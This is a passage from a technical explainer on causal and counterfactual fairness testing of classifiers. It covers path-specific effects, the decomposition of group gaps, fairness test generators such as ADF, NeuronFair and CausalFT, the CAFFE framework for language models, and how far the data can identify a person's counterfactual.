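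*Path-specific counterfactual fairness*, the definition in Chiappa and Gillam, requires that the decision stay the same if the protected attribute had been different along the unfair paths only. With one mediator M, a fair path through M and an unfair direct path, the condition given in *Causal Inference with Latent Variables* (2024) amounts to

E[Ŷ(a′, M_a) | x, a] = E[Ŷ(a, M_a) | x, a]

where M_a is the value the mediator takes under the person's actual attribute a. If the path through years worked is allowed, the verdicts on the woman with X = 6 are reversed, so that Network 1 no longer discriminates against her and Network 2's decision becomes the discriminatory one.

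Now suppose that she has savings of $15,000, which gives V = 2. Her counterfactual depends on which paths are unfair:

| Unfair paths | Years worked | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex → decision only | 6 | $15,000 |
| Sex → decision and sex → savings | 6 | $20,000 |
| All paths | 9 | $29,000 |

A network that requires $18,000 in savings refuses her but would approve the counterfactuals in the second and third rows. A network that requires $25,000 would approve only the third. The first row is the attribute-only test, and the third is the full graph-based test. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) confirms that when path-specific fairness covers every path, it is the same as counterfactual fairness.

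In a linear model, the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows. Being a woman changes savings by −5 directly and by −3 × 3 = −9 through years worked, or −14 in total. Chiappa and Gillam give a larger example in which A influences two mediators, M and L, M also influences L, and all three influence the outcome Y. If the direct path and every path that starts with A → M are unfair, the unfair effect is

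θ_AY + θ_AM · (θ_MY + θ_ML · θ_LY)

where θ_AM is the coefficient on the arrow from A to M, and so on. The path A → L → Y is fair, so it does not appear.

*Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) defines discrimination as the average effect along the unfair paths and keeps this average within chosen limits. When predicting, its method averages over all descendants of the attribute along those paths, so two women with different savings could receive the same prediction. Chiappa and Gillam instead correct the individual's record, here from $15,000 to $20,000, which preserves her personal V. This uses more of the information about her but depends on having the right equation.

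Sometimes the data and the graph do not determine the effect along a path. Nabi and Shpitser argue that the discrimination then cannot be removed without further assumptions. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports that Wu and colleagues instead calculate upper and lower bounds on the effect.

### Splitting a group gap into parts

Paths can also explain a gap between groups. Plečko and Bareinboim build on a 2018 paper by Zhang and Bareinboim that splits the gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts. The spurious part comes from variables that are associated with the protected attribute but do not descend from it. Let A = 1 for men and 0 for women, and let Ŷ(1, M₀) be the decision when the direct path carries the value for men and the mediators are as they would be for a woman. Apart from differences in sign convention, the parts are:

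- direct = P(Ŷ(1, M₀) = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ(0, M₀) = 1 | A = 0)
- indirect = P(Ŷ(1, M₁) = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ(1, M₀) = 1 | A = 0)
- spurious = P(Ŷ(1, M₁) = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ(1, M₁) = 1 | A = 0)

The calculation starts with the women, changes their sex on the direct path, changes their mediators, and then replaces them with the actual men. Each step gives one part of the gap, and the three parts add up to the whole gap because the intermediate terms cancel.

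Without hidden confounders, an analyst can estimate all three from ordinary records. Let r(a, m, c) be the approval rate among people with attribute a, mediators m and confounders c. Then, summing over every m and c:

- direct = Σ [r(1, m, c) − r(0, m, c)] · P(m | A = 0, c) · P(c | A = 0)
- indirect = Σ r(1, m, c) · [P(m | A = 1, c) − P(m | A = 0, c)] · P(c | A = 0)
- spurious = Σ r(1, m, c) · P(m | A = 1, c) · [P(c | A = 1) − P(c | A = 0)]

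Here is an invented example. Among a bank's applicants, 60% of men and 40% of women are over 40. A younger woman has a 30% chance of having a permanent job. Being a man adds 20 points to that chance, and so does being over 40. The bank approves 20% of younger women without a permanent job. Being a man adds 10 points to the approval rate, a permanent job adds 40, and being over 40 adds 10. The bank therefore approves 60.8% of men and 39.2% of women, and the gap of 21.6 points splits as follows:

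- The direct part is 10 points.
- The indirect part is 0.2 × 40 = 8 points, because men are 20 points more likely to have a permanent job at any given age.
- The spurious part is 0.2 × (10 + 0.2 × 40) = 3.6 points, because more of the men are over 40, and age raises approval both directly and through jobs.

The split between direct and indirect effects is less clear when they interact. Suppose that another bank approves 80% of men and 40% of women who have permanent jobs, but 20% of applicants of either sex who don't. If 70% of men and 50% of women have permanent jobs and there are no confounders, the gap in approval rates is 32 points. Changing sex first gives a direct effect of 20 points and an indirect effect of 12. Changing job status first gives a direct effect of 28 points and an indirect effect of 4. Neither order is more correct. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) warns that there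 may be no linear connection between direct and indirect discrimination.

Averages can also hide discrimination completely. In an example from Plečko and Bareinboim, a company is 20 percentage points less likely to hire women than men among younger applicants, and 20 percentage points less likely to hire men than women among older ones. If the two age groups are the same size, the average direct effect is zero. A nonzero direct effect is therefore enough to show that the direct path is active, but the path can also be active when the average effect is zero. Calculating the effect separately for narrower groups, in this case age groups, addresses this problem.

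### Who decides which paths are allowed

No algorithm can learn from the data which paths are fair. Silva calls this a value judgement that people must make. Nabi and Shpitser say the answer depends on the domain, since a physical fitness test may be a legitimate reason for hiring fewer women in construction, but not in accounting. In practice, if a court or regulator has not already decided, whoever labels the variables does, and that may be an engineer.

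The law provides some guidance. US courts distinguish *disparate treatment*, treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, from *disparate impact*, where an apparently neutral practice harms one group more than another. European law makes a broadly similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Plečko and Bareinboim match disparate treatment to the direct path, and disparate impact to the indirect and spurious ones. Nabi and Shpitser support the first match with a 1996 US appeals court ruling, which asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". They interpret this as the direct effect, with the mediators held at their original values. Álvarez, in *Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, calls the person in such a comparison the *ceteris paribus* comparator. The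 alternative is a *mutatis mutandis* comparator, whose other features change along with the protected attribute.

The match is imperfect in at least three ways:

- US law permits some practices with a disparate impact if they are necessary for the business, so an indirect path is not unlawful in itself.
- Disparate impact can include spurious effects. The network that classes everyone under 30 as high-risk is counterfactually fair, but its 20-point racial gap could still be a legal problem.
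- A rule against using sex would prohibit Network 2, even though it uses sex only to undo a disadvantage.

Lenders may argue that a path should be allowed because it reflects a real risk. Silva imagines a business owner whose community is prejudiced against their ethnic group, which makes the business more likely to fail. A counterfactually fair prediction would ignore part of this risk, and the owner could end up in debt. Silva accepts this as a serious criticism and suggests spreading the cost of failure through public funds, charities or tax incentives for banks. On this view, choosing which paths count as unfair partly determines who bears the financial cost of other people's prejudice.

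### What the software computes

Plečko and Bareinboim released an R package, faircause, for their decomposition. In 2025, Amazon presented a Python package, which Mahajan describes in *CausalFairnessInAction*. Its user supplies the features, outcomes and predictions, and lists which columns are protected attributes, mediators and confounders. The package can split a gap in approval rates into direct, indirect and spurious parts, split a gap in error rates, or test individual predictions for counterfactual fairness. When effects interact, it averages the results from the two orders of calculation, so the bank's 32-point gap would split into a direct part of 24 points and an indirect part of 8.

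For the gap in approval rates, the package assumes Plečko and Bareinboim's *standard fairness model*, a graph that sorts every variable into four groups: the protected attribute, the confounders, the mediators and the outcome. The user does not need to know how the mediators influence one another, but must assume that no hidden confounders link the groups, except between the attribute and the recorded confounders. The package does not check this assumption or infer the graph. The test of individual predictions requires a complete causal graph, to which the package fits equations.

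Mahajan trained a logistic regression on COMPAS and found that it was 32.6 percentage points more likely to classify Black defendants as high-risk than white ones. Of that gap, 15.4 points were direct, 7.1 were indirect and 10.1 were spurious, coming from age and gender. Mahajan attributes most of the gap to disparate treatment, but the direct part is only 47% of it. For Adult, the gap between men and women was 20.3 points, of which 16.5 were direct and 3.9 indirect (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). In the graph for Adult, country of residence is a cause of gender, a choice made to replicate an earlier analysis.

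Because the package treats all the mediators as one group, it cannot give separate figures for education and occupation in Adult. Someone who considers one of them fair and the other unfair would need a path-specific effect, and Mahajan says the stricter assumptions behind such effects limit this extension. Splitting error rates is even more restricted, because it requires a model that uses no mediators. On Adult, that model predicted a low income for everyone, so there was nothing to split.

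One of the results also looks wrong. A model of law school grades had a gap of 0.978 between white and Black students, with a direct part of 0.554, an indirect part of 0.429 and no confounders. Yet in the individual test, changing a student's race altered the prediction by only 0.001, and Mahajan concludes that the model is counterfactually fair. This contradicts Rosenblatt and Witter's first theorem, which states that a counterfactually fair model has no gap when there are no confounders. The individual test uses separately fitted equations, which may not reproduce the data.

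### Are the features effects of race and sex, or part of them?

All these methods assume that a protected attribute is separate from its effects. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu reject this assumption, arguing that many features that causal graphs show as effects of race or sex are part of what it means to belong to that race or sex in a particular society. On this view, social expectations about which subjects and careers suit women are part of what makes "woman" a social category, rather than effects of a biological fact. If so, nobody can change a person's sex while holding all of these features fixed, and there is no clean division between direct and indirect effects.

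In the Berkeley model, whether the 14-point gap is direct or indirect depends on how gender is defined, even though the data and the admissions rule stay the same. The whole gap is indirect if department choice is an effect of gender, but direct if the tendency to choose certain departments is part of gender, because there is then no separate mediator. Rosenblatt and Witter cite a related argument by Kasirzadeh and Smart, who conclude that counterfactual fairness may require an incoherent theory of social categories.

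Silva replies to a version of this objection which says that no aspect of race can be a cause because no single intervention acts on all of them. He calls this argument a "zombie" and points to careful work in obesity research on the causal effects of other composite variables. He is right that the inference fails. But Kohler-Hausmann and Hu can accept that some aspects of race have effects and still ask who decides which aspects belong to race and which are consequences of it.

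Another reply is to intervene on something more specific. Kilbertus and colleagues recommend intervening on proxies such as names, because interventions on race or gender are hard even to imagine. Researchers have done this by sending employers identical résumés under white-sounding and African-American-sounding names. This experiment is well defined whatever race is, but it detects only discrimination that the name triggers. The same reply works for a neural network's direct path, because changing a value in a column of the network's input data is a well-defined operation. The objection is therefore weak against the attribute-only test as a description of the network, but much stronger against tests that update a person's other features.

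In a third reply, Nabi and Shpitser accept that race and sex have many parts, and explain direct and indirect effects by dividing a cause into components. Smoking, for example, exposes people to both smoke and nicotine, while a nicotine patch provides only the nicotine. Similarly, the sex that an admissions officer reads on a form could be one component, and the upbringing that steers an applicant towards a department could be another. The direct effect is then the effect of the first component alone. This clearly separates direct from indirect effects in the Berkeley case, but only if the components can vary separately, which Kohler-Hausmann and Hu doubt.

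## How the graph guides the search for discriminatory inputs

Themis can use a few thousand random inputs to estimate how often a network discriminates. But to repair the network, engineers need the discriminatory instances themselves, preferably many of them, to use as training examples. Trying every input would take too long. The KDD census dataset, for example, has 19 features, which allow about 4 × 10¹⁵ inputs. At a million inputs per second, a network would take about 130 years to process them all. Experiments usually test only 10,000 inputs, so the test generator has to choose them well.

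### Following the gradient

Many generators for neural networks use the *gradient*, which shows how quickly the network's output changes as each feature increases. Suppose a network scores loan applicants from 0 to 1 and approves those above 0.5. A woman's record scores 0.30, and the same record with her sex changed scores 0.38. The network rejects both, so her record is not a discriminatory instance under the attribute-only test. But if each extra unit of working time adds 0.05 to both scores, three extra units raise them to 0.45 and 0.53, and the network then rejects the woman and approves the man.

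Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, use this idea in a generator called ADF (Adversarial Discrimination Finder). It has two phases. The *global phase* looks for discriminatory instances in different parts of the input space:

1. Choose a real record from the dataset as a seed.
2. Try every other value of the protected attribute. If the decision changes, the record is a discriminatory instance, and the search from this seed ends.
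3. Otherwise, keep the altered copy whose output differs most from the original's.
4. Calculate the gradients for both records. Wherever the two gradients for an unprotected feature have the same sign, move that feature one step in both records, in the direction that pushes the predictions away from the recorded outcome.
5. Move any impossible values back into the permitted range and return to step 2, up to a maximum number of rounds.

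In one example, the seed is a person in the Adult dataset who works 40 hours a week and whose country is coded 100, meaning "missing". One round raised the hours to 41, changed three category codes by one, and changed the country code to 39. The new record is a discriminatory instance because changing its gender changes the predicted income. The country changed only because a step down from 100 gives 99, which is not a valid code, so ADF replaced it with the highest valid code, 39. Country codes also have no natural order, so a step between two valid codes can lead to an unrelated country.

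The *local phase* looks for more instances close to those already found. It tries to leave both predictions as they are, so it mostly alters features that have little influence on the network. If g_i and g′_i are the two records' gradients for feature i, ADF chooses that feature with probability

p_i = (1/(|g_i| + |g′_i|)) / Σ_j (1/(|g_j| + |g′_j|))

where the sum runs over the unprotected features. ADF then moves the chosen feature one step up or down at random and repeats the attribute-only test. In the Adult example, working hours had a probability of 0.61. ADF lowered them from 41 to 40 and counted the result as another discriminatory instance. Large counts are therefore less impressive than they look, since two instances can describe the same person working one hour more or less.

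Later generators refine this approach. EIDIG, the method in *Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search* (2021), keeps the two phases but reuses gradient information from earlier steps to save time. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *NeuronFair*, identify the neurons whose activation changes most when the protected attribute changes, and search for inputs that make those changes larger. They compared their generator, also called NeuronFair, with four others. In a separate test limited to 500 seconds, NeuronFair found 4,048 discriminatory instances for gender in Adult, and SymbGen found 195. The table compares NeuronFair with the other three generators on the same dataset and attribute, without that limit. Aequitas is an older generator that makes random changes around the instances it has found.

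| Generator | Discriminatory instances | Share of generated inputs | Seconds per 1,000 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | 1,995 | 8.4% | 346 |
| ADF | 33,365 | 16.4% | 298 |
| EIDIG | 57,386 | 27.2% | 156 |
| NeuronFair | 122,370 | 28.2% | 122 |

NeuronFair found more than twice as many instances as EIDIG, mostly because it generated more inputs. Their success rates were almost the same. On COMPAS, NeuronFair found fewer instances (11,232 against EIDIG's 13,451).

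The choice of seeds also affects how many discriminatory instances a generator finds. Ma, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances*, train a second model on a copy of the data with everyone's protected attribute changed. They look for seeds among the records on which the two models disagree. With these seeds, existing generators found 3,038 discriminatory instances on average, compared with 1,803 before.

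### Adding a causal graph

None of these generators uses information about how people's features influence one another. Du and Chen add this information with CausalFT, a layer of software that fits around an existing generator. They start from the observation that a protected attribute often affects a prediction in combination with one other feature. In a network trained on Adult, for example, the effect of age depended strongly on marital status but much less on education. CausalFT uses a causal graph to choose one such feature, and then treats it differently from the rest:

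1. Learn a graph from the training data with LiNGAM, an algorithm that assumes linear relationships and non-Gaussian noise.
2. Find the causal paths from the protected attribute to the recorded outcome, and list the features on them that the attribute influences directly.
3. Score each listed feature with the formula below, and select the one with the highest score.
4. Form pairs of records that may differ in both the protected attribute and the selected feature, but in nothing else.
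5. Let the generator alter the other features while these two stay fixed in each record.
6. Break up any pair that still differs in both features. For each of its records, look in the test data for a new partner that differs only in the protected attribute and gets a different decision. Discard the record if there is none.

The score for a protected attribute A and a candidate feature M is

c(A, M) = (θ/n²) · Σ_α Σ_β |P(Y = 1 | do(A = α)) − P(Y = 1 | do(M = β))|

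Here α and β run over the possible values of A and M, and θ is LiNGAM's coefficient for the arrow from A to M. Dividing by n² turns the sum into an average if each feature has n values. CausalFT calculates the score 20 times, each time from 100 random records, and takes the median. In a law school dataset with race as the protected attribute, the admission test score (LSAT) ranked first with 4.75, and the second-ranked feature had 2.29.

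Du and Chen illustrate the remaining steps with age as the protected attribute and weekly working hours as the selected feature. The numbers in their example are codes:

| Record | Age | Hours | The other nine features |
|---|---|---|---|
| First record, at the start | 25 | 7 | 0, 3, 4, 6, 3, 8, 1, 1, 2 |
| Second record, at the start | 11 | 1 | 0, 3, 4, 6, 3, 8, 1, 1, 2 |
| First record, after the generator's changes | 25 | 7 | 1, 2, 3, 7, 5, 9, 2, 3, 4 |
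| Second record, after the generator's changes | 11 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 7, 5, 9, 2, 3, 4 |
| New partner for the first record | 17 | 7 | 1, 2, 3, 7, 5, 9, 2, 3, 4 |
| New partner for the second record | 13 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 7, 5, 9, 2, 3, 4 |

An ordinary generator would start with two records that differ only in age. CausalFT starts with two that also differ in hours, which makes it easier to find a pair that gets different decisions, but some of those decisions differ because of hours alone. Re-pairing removes these cases because each record and its new partner have the same hours. This example is hypothetical; in the experiments on Adult, CausalFT selected marital status as the partner feature for age.

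CausalFT also requires one record in every final pair to come from the test data, so that at least one describes a real person. The other may still be unrealistic, especially when the selected feature is closely tied to the protected attribute. For gender in Adult, the selected feature was "relationship", whose values include "husband" and "wife". Changing only the gender of a husband produces a female husband, which was not legally possible in the United States in 1994.

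### Detection results

Du and Chen used eight datasets with two or three protected attributes each, making 18 pairs of dataset and attribute. They tested two neural networks, a logistic regression and a random forest with six input generators. ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair use a model's internal workings, while SG, ExpGA and BREAM need only its outputs. Du and Chen used three measures, which were the share of discriminatory instances and the sizes of the statistical parity and equal opportunity differences among the generated inputs. Combining the pairs, models, generators and measures gives 18 × 4 × 6 × 3 = 1,296 cases, each with ten runs of 10,000 inputs.

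Adding CausalFT significantly improved the generator's results in 1,209 cases, or 93%. For example, when NeuronFair tested a six-layer network for gender discrimination on Dutch census data, it found 3,440 discriminatory instances with CausalFT and 3,020 without. The size of the gain varied a lot. CausalFT raised SG's count from 1,900 to 2,540 for race in the Crime dataset with a five-layer network, but raised ADF's only from 1,750 to 1,800 for gender in Adult with logistic regression. Even small differences could be significant because results varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of usually about 30 instances.

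For gender in Adult with the five-layer network, two of the six generators found fewer discriminatory instances with CausalFT. EIDIG dropped from 3,080 to 3,010 and ExpGA from 2,670 to 2,490. On average, the generators produced 2,615 pairs on their own and 4,314 with CausalFT. Of the 4,314, 649 were invalid, and CausalFT repaired 476. Usable pairs therefore rose by 58%, but discriminatory instances rose by only 4% on average, so most of the extra pairs added no new instances.

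Two-thirds of the 1,296 cases measure gaps between groups of generated inputs, which are harder to interpret. CausalFT starts with pairs that differ in a second feature as well as the protected attribute, so the men and women it generates may be less alike than those from an ordinary generator. A larger gap in approval rates could therefore come from that second feature rather than from more direct discrimination by the network.

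CausalFT adds little running time and takes little code to set up. The causal analysis took between 8 and 78 seconds, and the whole procedure took at most about 270 seconds longer than the generator alone. Du and Chen estimate that connecting CausalFT to a new generator takes 50 to 100 lines of code.

### What the graph contributes

CausalFT's final test is still the attribute-only test, so it cannot detect the indirect influence of sex in Network 1 from the earlier example. That network requires eight years of work. During the search, CausalFT might pair a woman who has worked for six years with a man who has worked for nine. The network refuses her and approves him, so the pair is useful for the search. But the final test compares her with a man who has also worked for six years, and the network refuses him too.

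The looser definition that CausalFT uses during the search could not replace the final test, because it allows the selected feature to take any value, whereas the graph-based test calculates the value the person would have had. If the woman's partner could have worked any number of years, every network that makes real use of work experience would fail.

The method in *Fairness Invariants* (2026) is closer to a graph-based test. When it changes the protected attribute in an input to a symbolic program, it also updates the unprotected features that depend on that attribute. For neural networks, though, it uses an implementation of Themis.

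Mistakes in the graph do less harm than they would in a graph-based test, because the graph only guides the search. CausalFT runs the network on both records in each final pair, so a wrong arrow can make the search less productive but cannot create a false finding. This matters for Adult, whose graph includes the implausible arrow from marital status to gender. In one case study, Du and Chen also describe marital status as the feature most relevant to gender. Under their method, that should mean gender directly influences marital status, but a graph without cycles cannot contain both arrows.

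The argument given for LiNGAM is that it produces similar graphs when the data is resampled, although this doesn't show that the graphs are correct, since an algorithm can draw the same wrong arrow every time. Across 1,000 resampled versions of the data, pairs of LiNGAM graphs differed by 1.6 arrows on average, compared with 2.1 and 2.6 for two other algorithms.

The scoring formula is a bigger problem. It compares an intervention on the protected attribute with an intervention on a different feature, which does not measure how much of the attribute's effect passes through that feature. Suppose that the probability of a good outcome is 0.3 under do(A = 0) and 0.5 under do(A = 1). Consider two candidate features with the same θ:

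| Candidate | P(Y = 1) under do(M = 0) | P(Y = 1) under do(M = 1) | The four absolute differences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As influential as A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0 | 0.1 |
| No influence on the outcome | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 |

The two candidates get the same score, although the second could not carry any effect of A to the outcome because the product of the coefficients along its path would be zero.

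The coefficient θ can also make the ranking depend on how the data are recorded. A difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so if the sum is an average, a score of 4.75 requires a θ of at least 4.75. The size of θ depends on the units. Recording a test score in tenths of a point would multiply θ by ten and could move that feature to the top of the ranking, unless the software first puts all the features on a common scale. The sign of θ depends on which group has the code 1. In the equation X = 10 − 3A + U, being a woman reduces years worked, so θ is −3, and the formula as written would rank years worked below any feature with a positive coefficient. If men had the code 1 instead, θ would be 3.

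Even a flawed ranking may help the search. Du and Chen compared their causal ranking with a correlation-based one from FairRF, a method for training fairer models, and left the rest of CausalFT unchanged. This is a better test of the graph than the comparison with unaided generators, where only CausalFT benefits from re-pairing. The causal ranking did better in 831 of the 1,296 cases, similarly in 432, and worse in 33.

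The 432 similar cases arose because both rankings selected the same feature for six of the 18 combinations of dataset and protected attribute (6 × 4 × 6 × 3 = 432). When they selected different features, the causal ranking did better in 831 of 864 cases, or 96%. All 864 cases come from just 12 choices of feature. In Adult, for example, the causal ranking selected relationship for gender and native country for race, while FairRF selected employer type and education. A choice that happens to suit a dataset can do better with every generator and model, so the 864 cases aren't independent.

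The difference may also be due to something unrelated to causality, the number of values the selected feature can take. Du and Chen mention that FairRF often selects features with many possible values. CausalFT keeps the selected feature fixed while the generator alters the others, so fixing a feature with 100 values leaves the generator a hundredth of the combinations around each record, while fixing one with five values leaves a fifth. Du and Chen use this to explain why searches with FairRF produced more duplicates and took longer. It could also explain why those searches found fewer discriminatory instances.

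The experiments do not include a randomly chosen feature as a control, which would have been useful, especially if it had the same number of values as the causal choice. They also omit what seems the most natural alternative, choosing a feature that interacts with the protected attribute inside the network. Such a feature should help the search, and Du and Chen's plots of the network's predictions already show this kind of interaction between age and marital status. CausalFT instead chooses the feature from a graph of causal relationships in the world, which it learns from the recorded outcomes without running the network. The network may not use a strong causal relationship in that graph, or may combine two features that have no causal connection.

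CausalFT found more discriminatory instances when Du and Chen used more of the training data to learn the graph, which suggests that the graph contains useful information. However, more data would also have made a correlation ranking more accurate. The experiments therefore support giving one well-chosen feature special treatment during the search, but they do not show that the feature has to be chosen by causal analysis.

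### Text and images

A tester can change a person's sex in a table by changing one value, but in a text or photograph they have to create the altered input, and the result depends on how they do it. A graph-based test would be harder still, because the tester would have to rewrite everything that descends from the attribute. In a woman's CV, that might include her jobs and career breaks as well as her name. The methods below do not use a causal graph and change only the references to a group or the apparent group membership.

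Zhang and colleagues extended ADF to text by listing words for each protected attribute, including 160 countries, and substituting one listed word for another. To search for discriminatory instances, ADF also replaces other words with ones of similar meaning. It found 2.68 times as many discriminatory instances as random replacement did.

Replacing a word with a similar one can still change what a sentence means. In one example, a network classifies Wikipedia comments as toxic or not, with ethnicity as the protected attribute. The original comment is a complaint about a racist list of terms for Jews and African Americans. ADF treated "Jews" as an unprotected word and replaced it with "Gypsies", which changed the ethnic groups in the comment before the test of ethnicity had begun. Replacing "many" with "several" was more successful.

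For photographs, Zheng and colleagues train a classifier to recognise a protected attribute such as gender, and then add a small disturbance to the pixels until the classifier's answer changes. If x is the image and y is its correct gender label, the disturbance is

Δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

where J is the classifier's error, ∇ₓ J is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and ε controls the size of the change. NeuronFair then looks for a second disturbance such that a face detector finds a face in only one of the two images.

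This does not necessarily change the apparent gender of the person in the photograph. The technique comes from research on *adversarial attacks*, which make a network give a wrong answer by changing its input too slightly to affect a human's judgement. The gender classifier also shares its image-processing layers with the face detector, so a disturbance that disrupts one may disrupt the other for reasons unrelated to gender. A useful control would be a disturbance of the same size that leaves the predicted gender unchanged. If the face detector failed just as often with that disturbance, the problem would be its sensitivity to noise.

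Language models add another difficulty because they output a paragraph instead of a yes or no. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAFFE, a framework for testing them. The tester specifies the purpose of the prompt (such as asking a question), any earlier conversation, the model's settings, and how similar two answers must be to count as fair. CAFFE then generates pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they mention.

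The prompts come from CrowS-Pairs, a collection of 1,508 pairs of sentences about stereotypes. Parziale and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o mini to reduce each sentence pair to a topic and two groups, such as emotional sensitivity, gay men and straight men, and corrected the results by hand. They then used the same model to write pairs of prompts, such as a question about how emotional sensitivity affects the lived experiences of gay men and the same question about straight men. They generated 12 prompt pairs for each topic and purpose because the amount of new vocabulary each pair added levelled off after about 12. This made 72,384 prompt pairs for four purposes.

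They say they test counterfactual fairness, but they define it as giving the same output for inputs that differ only in the protected attribute. This is the attribute-only test, except that it requires outputs with similar meaning instead of identical decisions. Many of the prompts also seem to call for different answers. For example, gay and straight men may experience emotional sensitivity differently, and a model that described them identically could be wrong about one group.

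CAFFE's results depend heavily on how it measures similarity. Parziale and colleagues tried three measures on a sample of 10,858 pairs, with a required similarity of 0.9. *Latent semantic analysis*, which relies on which words occur together, gave failure rates of 75% for GPT-4o mini, 93% for Llama 2 and 89% for Mistral 7B. A measure based on the language model BERT gave at most 6.3% for GPT-4o mini and less than 10% for the other two. They chose latent semantic analysis because it detected the most failures. But nobody had checked which failures were cases of unfairness, so the higher count doesn't show that it is the better measure.

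The threshold has a similar weakness. Parziale and colleagues justify 0.9 on the grounds that fairness researchers often accept deviations of up to 0.1 from perfect equality. But a similarity of 0.9 has no clear meaning, unlike a gap of 0.1 between two approval rates, because each similarity measure has its own scale. Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, and the study does not report how similar those answers would be. Without that baseline, readers cannot tell how many of the failures are due to the change of group.

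Parziale and colleagues acknowledge that different answers can both be appropriate, and they leave the final judgement to the tester. But they conclude that CAFFE detects unfairness better than METAL, an earlier framework that also alters prompts and compares the outputs. Under METAL, Llama 2's failure rate was about 32% when it had to detect toxic language and 68% when it had to judge sentiment. Under CAFFE, the rates were 94% and 99%. The METAL figures came from its own study, which used different prompts and identified failures differently, so CAFFE's higher rates may only mean that it is stricter.

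## What has to be assumed about the causal graph

The graph-based test depends on a causal model of the applicants. Its result can be wrong if the graph has the wrong arrows or omits a hidden confounder, if the model's equations are wrong, or if past decisions determined who is in the data. Even without these problems, the data may not be enough to determine a person's counterfactual.

### Four ways to get the wrong verdict

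In the earlier example, Network 1 discriminates against a woman who has worked for six years, because it requires eight years and her male counterfactual has worked for nine. But if sex has no effect on years worked, and the women in the data have worked less only because they are younger, the arrow from sex to years worked is a mistake. Without that arrow, her male counterfactual has also worked for six years, and the test finds no discrimination.

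The equations matter even when the arrows are right. Let β be the number of years by which being a woman reduces X, so that X = 10 − βA + U. Her male counterfactual has worked for 6 + β years, and Network 1 approves him only if β is at least 2.

| Assumed β | Her counterfactual's years of work | Decision about him | Women whom the graph-based test flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | Refuse | None |
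| 1 | 7 | Refuse | At least 7 but under 8 years |
| 2 | 8 | Approve | At least 6 but under 8 years |
| 3 | 9 | Approve | At least 5 but under 8 years |

Suppose an analyst estimates β as 3 from 100 men and 100 women, and years worked have a standard deviation of five within each sex. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 4.4, so the analyst cannot decide the woman's case from this sample.

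The counterfactual also depends on the form of the equation. If men average ten years of work and women seven, being a woman may reduce everyone's working time by three years or by 30%. A woman who has worked for 5.5 years has a counterfactual with 8.5 years under the first assumption and 7.9 under the second, and Network 1 approves only the one with 8.5. In *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019) built a classifier that would be fair if the background factors were simply added on, as U is here, and tested it on artificial data from a model where they were not. In one of the four groups they examined, changing the protected attribute turned every unfavourable decision into a favourable one.

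Hidden confounders mostly cause errors in conclusions about particular paths. The earlier equation for savings, in thousands of dollars, was S = 3X − 5A + V. Suppose that good health, which nobody recorded, both lengthens careers and raises savings, and that a year of work adds only $1,000 to savings instead of $3,000. Women still save $14,000 less on average, but their three lost years of work explain only $3,000 of that gap. The direct effect of sex is therefore $11,000 instead of $5,000. For a woman with savings of $15,000, correcting the direct effect alone gives $26,000 instead of $20,000. If the path through years worked is fair, a network that requires savings of $25,000 discriminates against her, although the analyst's equation implies that it does not. If every path is unfair, the confounder makes no difference, because her counterfactual savings are $29,000 in both cases.

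Selection is a common problem in lending because a bank learns who repays only among the people it approves. Suppose five men have worked for 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 years and five women for 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. The men average three more years than the women. If the bank keeps records only of people with at least eight years, the men in its records average 11 years and the women 10. An analyst using those records would conclude that β is 1, and Network 1 would pass the test for the woman with six years. According to Zuo and colleagues, counterfactual fairness reduces to demographic parity when there are both selection and confounders. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) discuss this problem at length in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness*.

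### When unlimited data are not enough

Suppose that the graph is correct, nothing is hidden, and the dataset is as large as anyone could want. Sex affects whether people have a permanent job, and a network approves exactly those who do. Among the applicants, 70% of men and 50% of women have permanent jobs. Would a woman without one have been approved as a man? Everyone belongs to one of four types, and at least two mixtures of the types fit the data:

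| Permanent job as a man? | Permanent job as a woman? | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 50% | 20% |
| Yes | No | 20% | 50% |
| No | Yes | 0% | 30% |
| No | No | 30% | 0% |

In both models, 70% of people would have a permanent job as men and 50% as women. The women without permanent jobs are the second and fourth types. In the first model, 20 out of every 50 of these women would have had a permanent job if they had been men, so the network would have approved 40% of them. In the second model, it would have approved them all. More records would confirm the 70% and the 50%, but they wouldn't show which model is correct.

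The two models are the extremes, so the data limit the answer to between 40% and 100%. *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) extends this reasoning to a general method for features with a limited number of values. The method lists every way each variable could respond to its causes, as the table does for jobs, and treats the share of people with each combination of responses as an unknown. A linear program then finds the smallest and largest unfair effect for which the shares are non-negative, add up to 1 and reproduce the observed data. Narrower bounds would require further assumptions.

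If both bounds lie within a chosen tolerance of zero, the network is fair for that group. If both lie beyond the tolerance on the same side, it is unfair. Otherwise, the data are not enough to decide. Wu and colleagues applied the method to eight groups in Adult, defined by age, education and marital status, with a tolerance of 0.1. By that rule, the network is unfair for four groups, fair for one and undecided for three. For example, the effect of sex lay between 0.44 and 0.53 in one of the unfair groups, and between −0.07 and 0.20 in one of the undecided groups.

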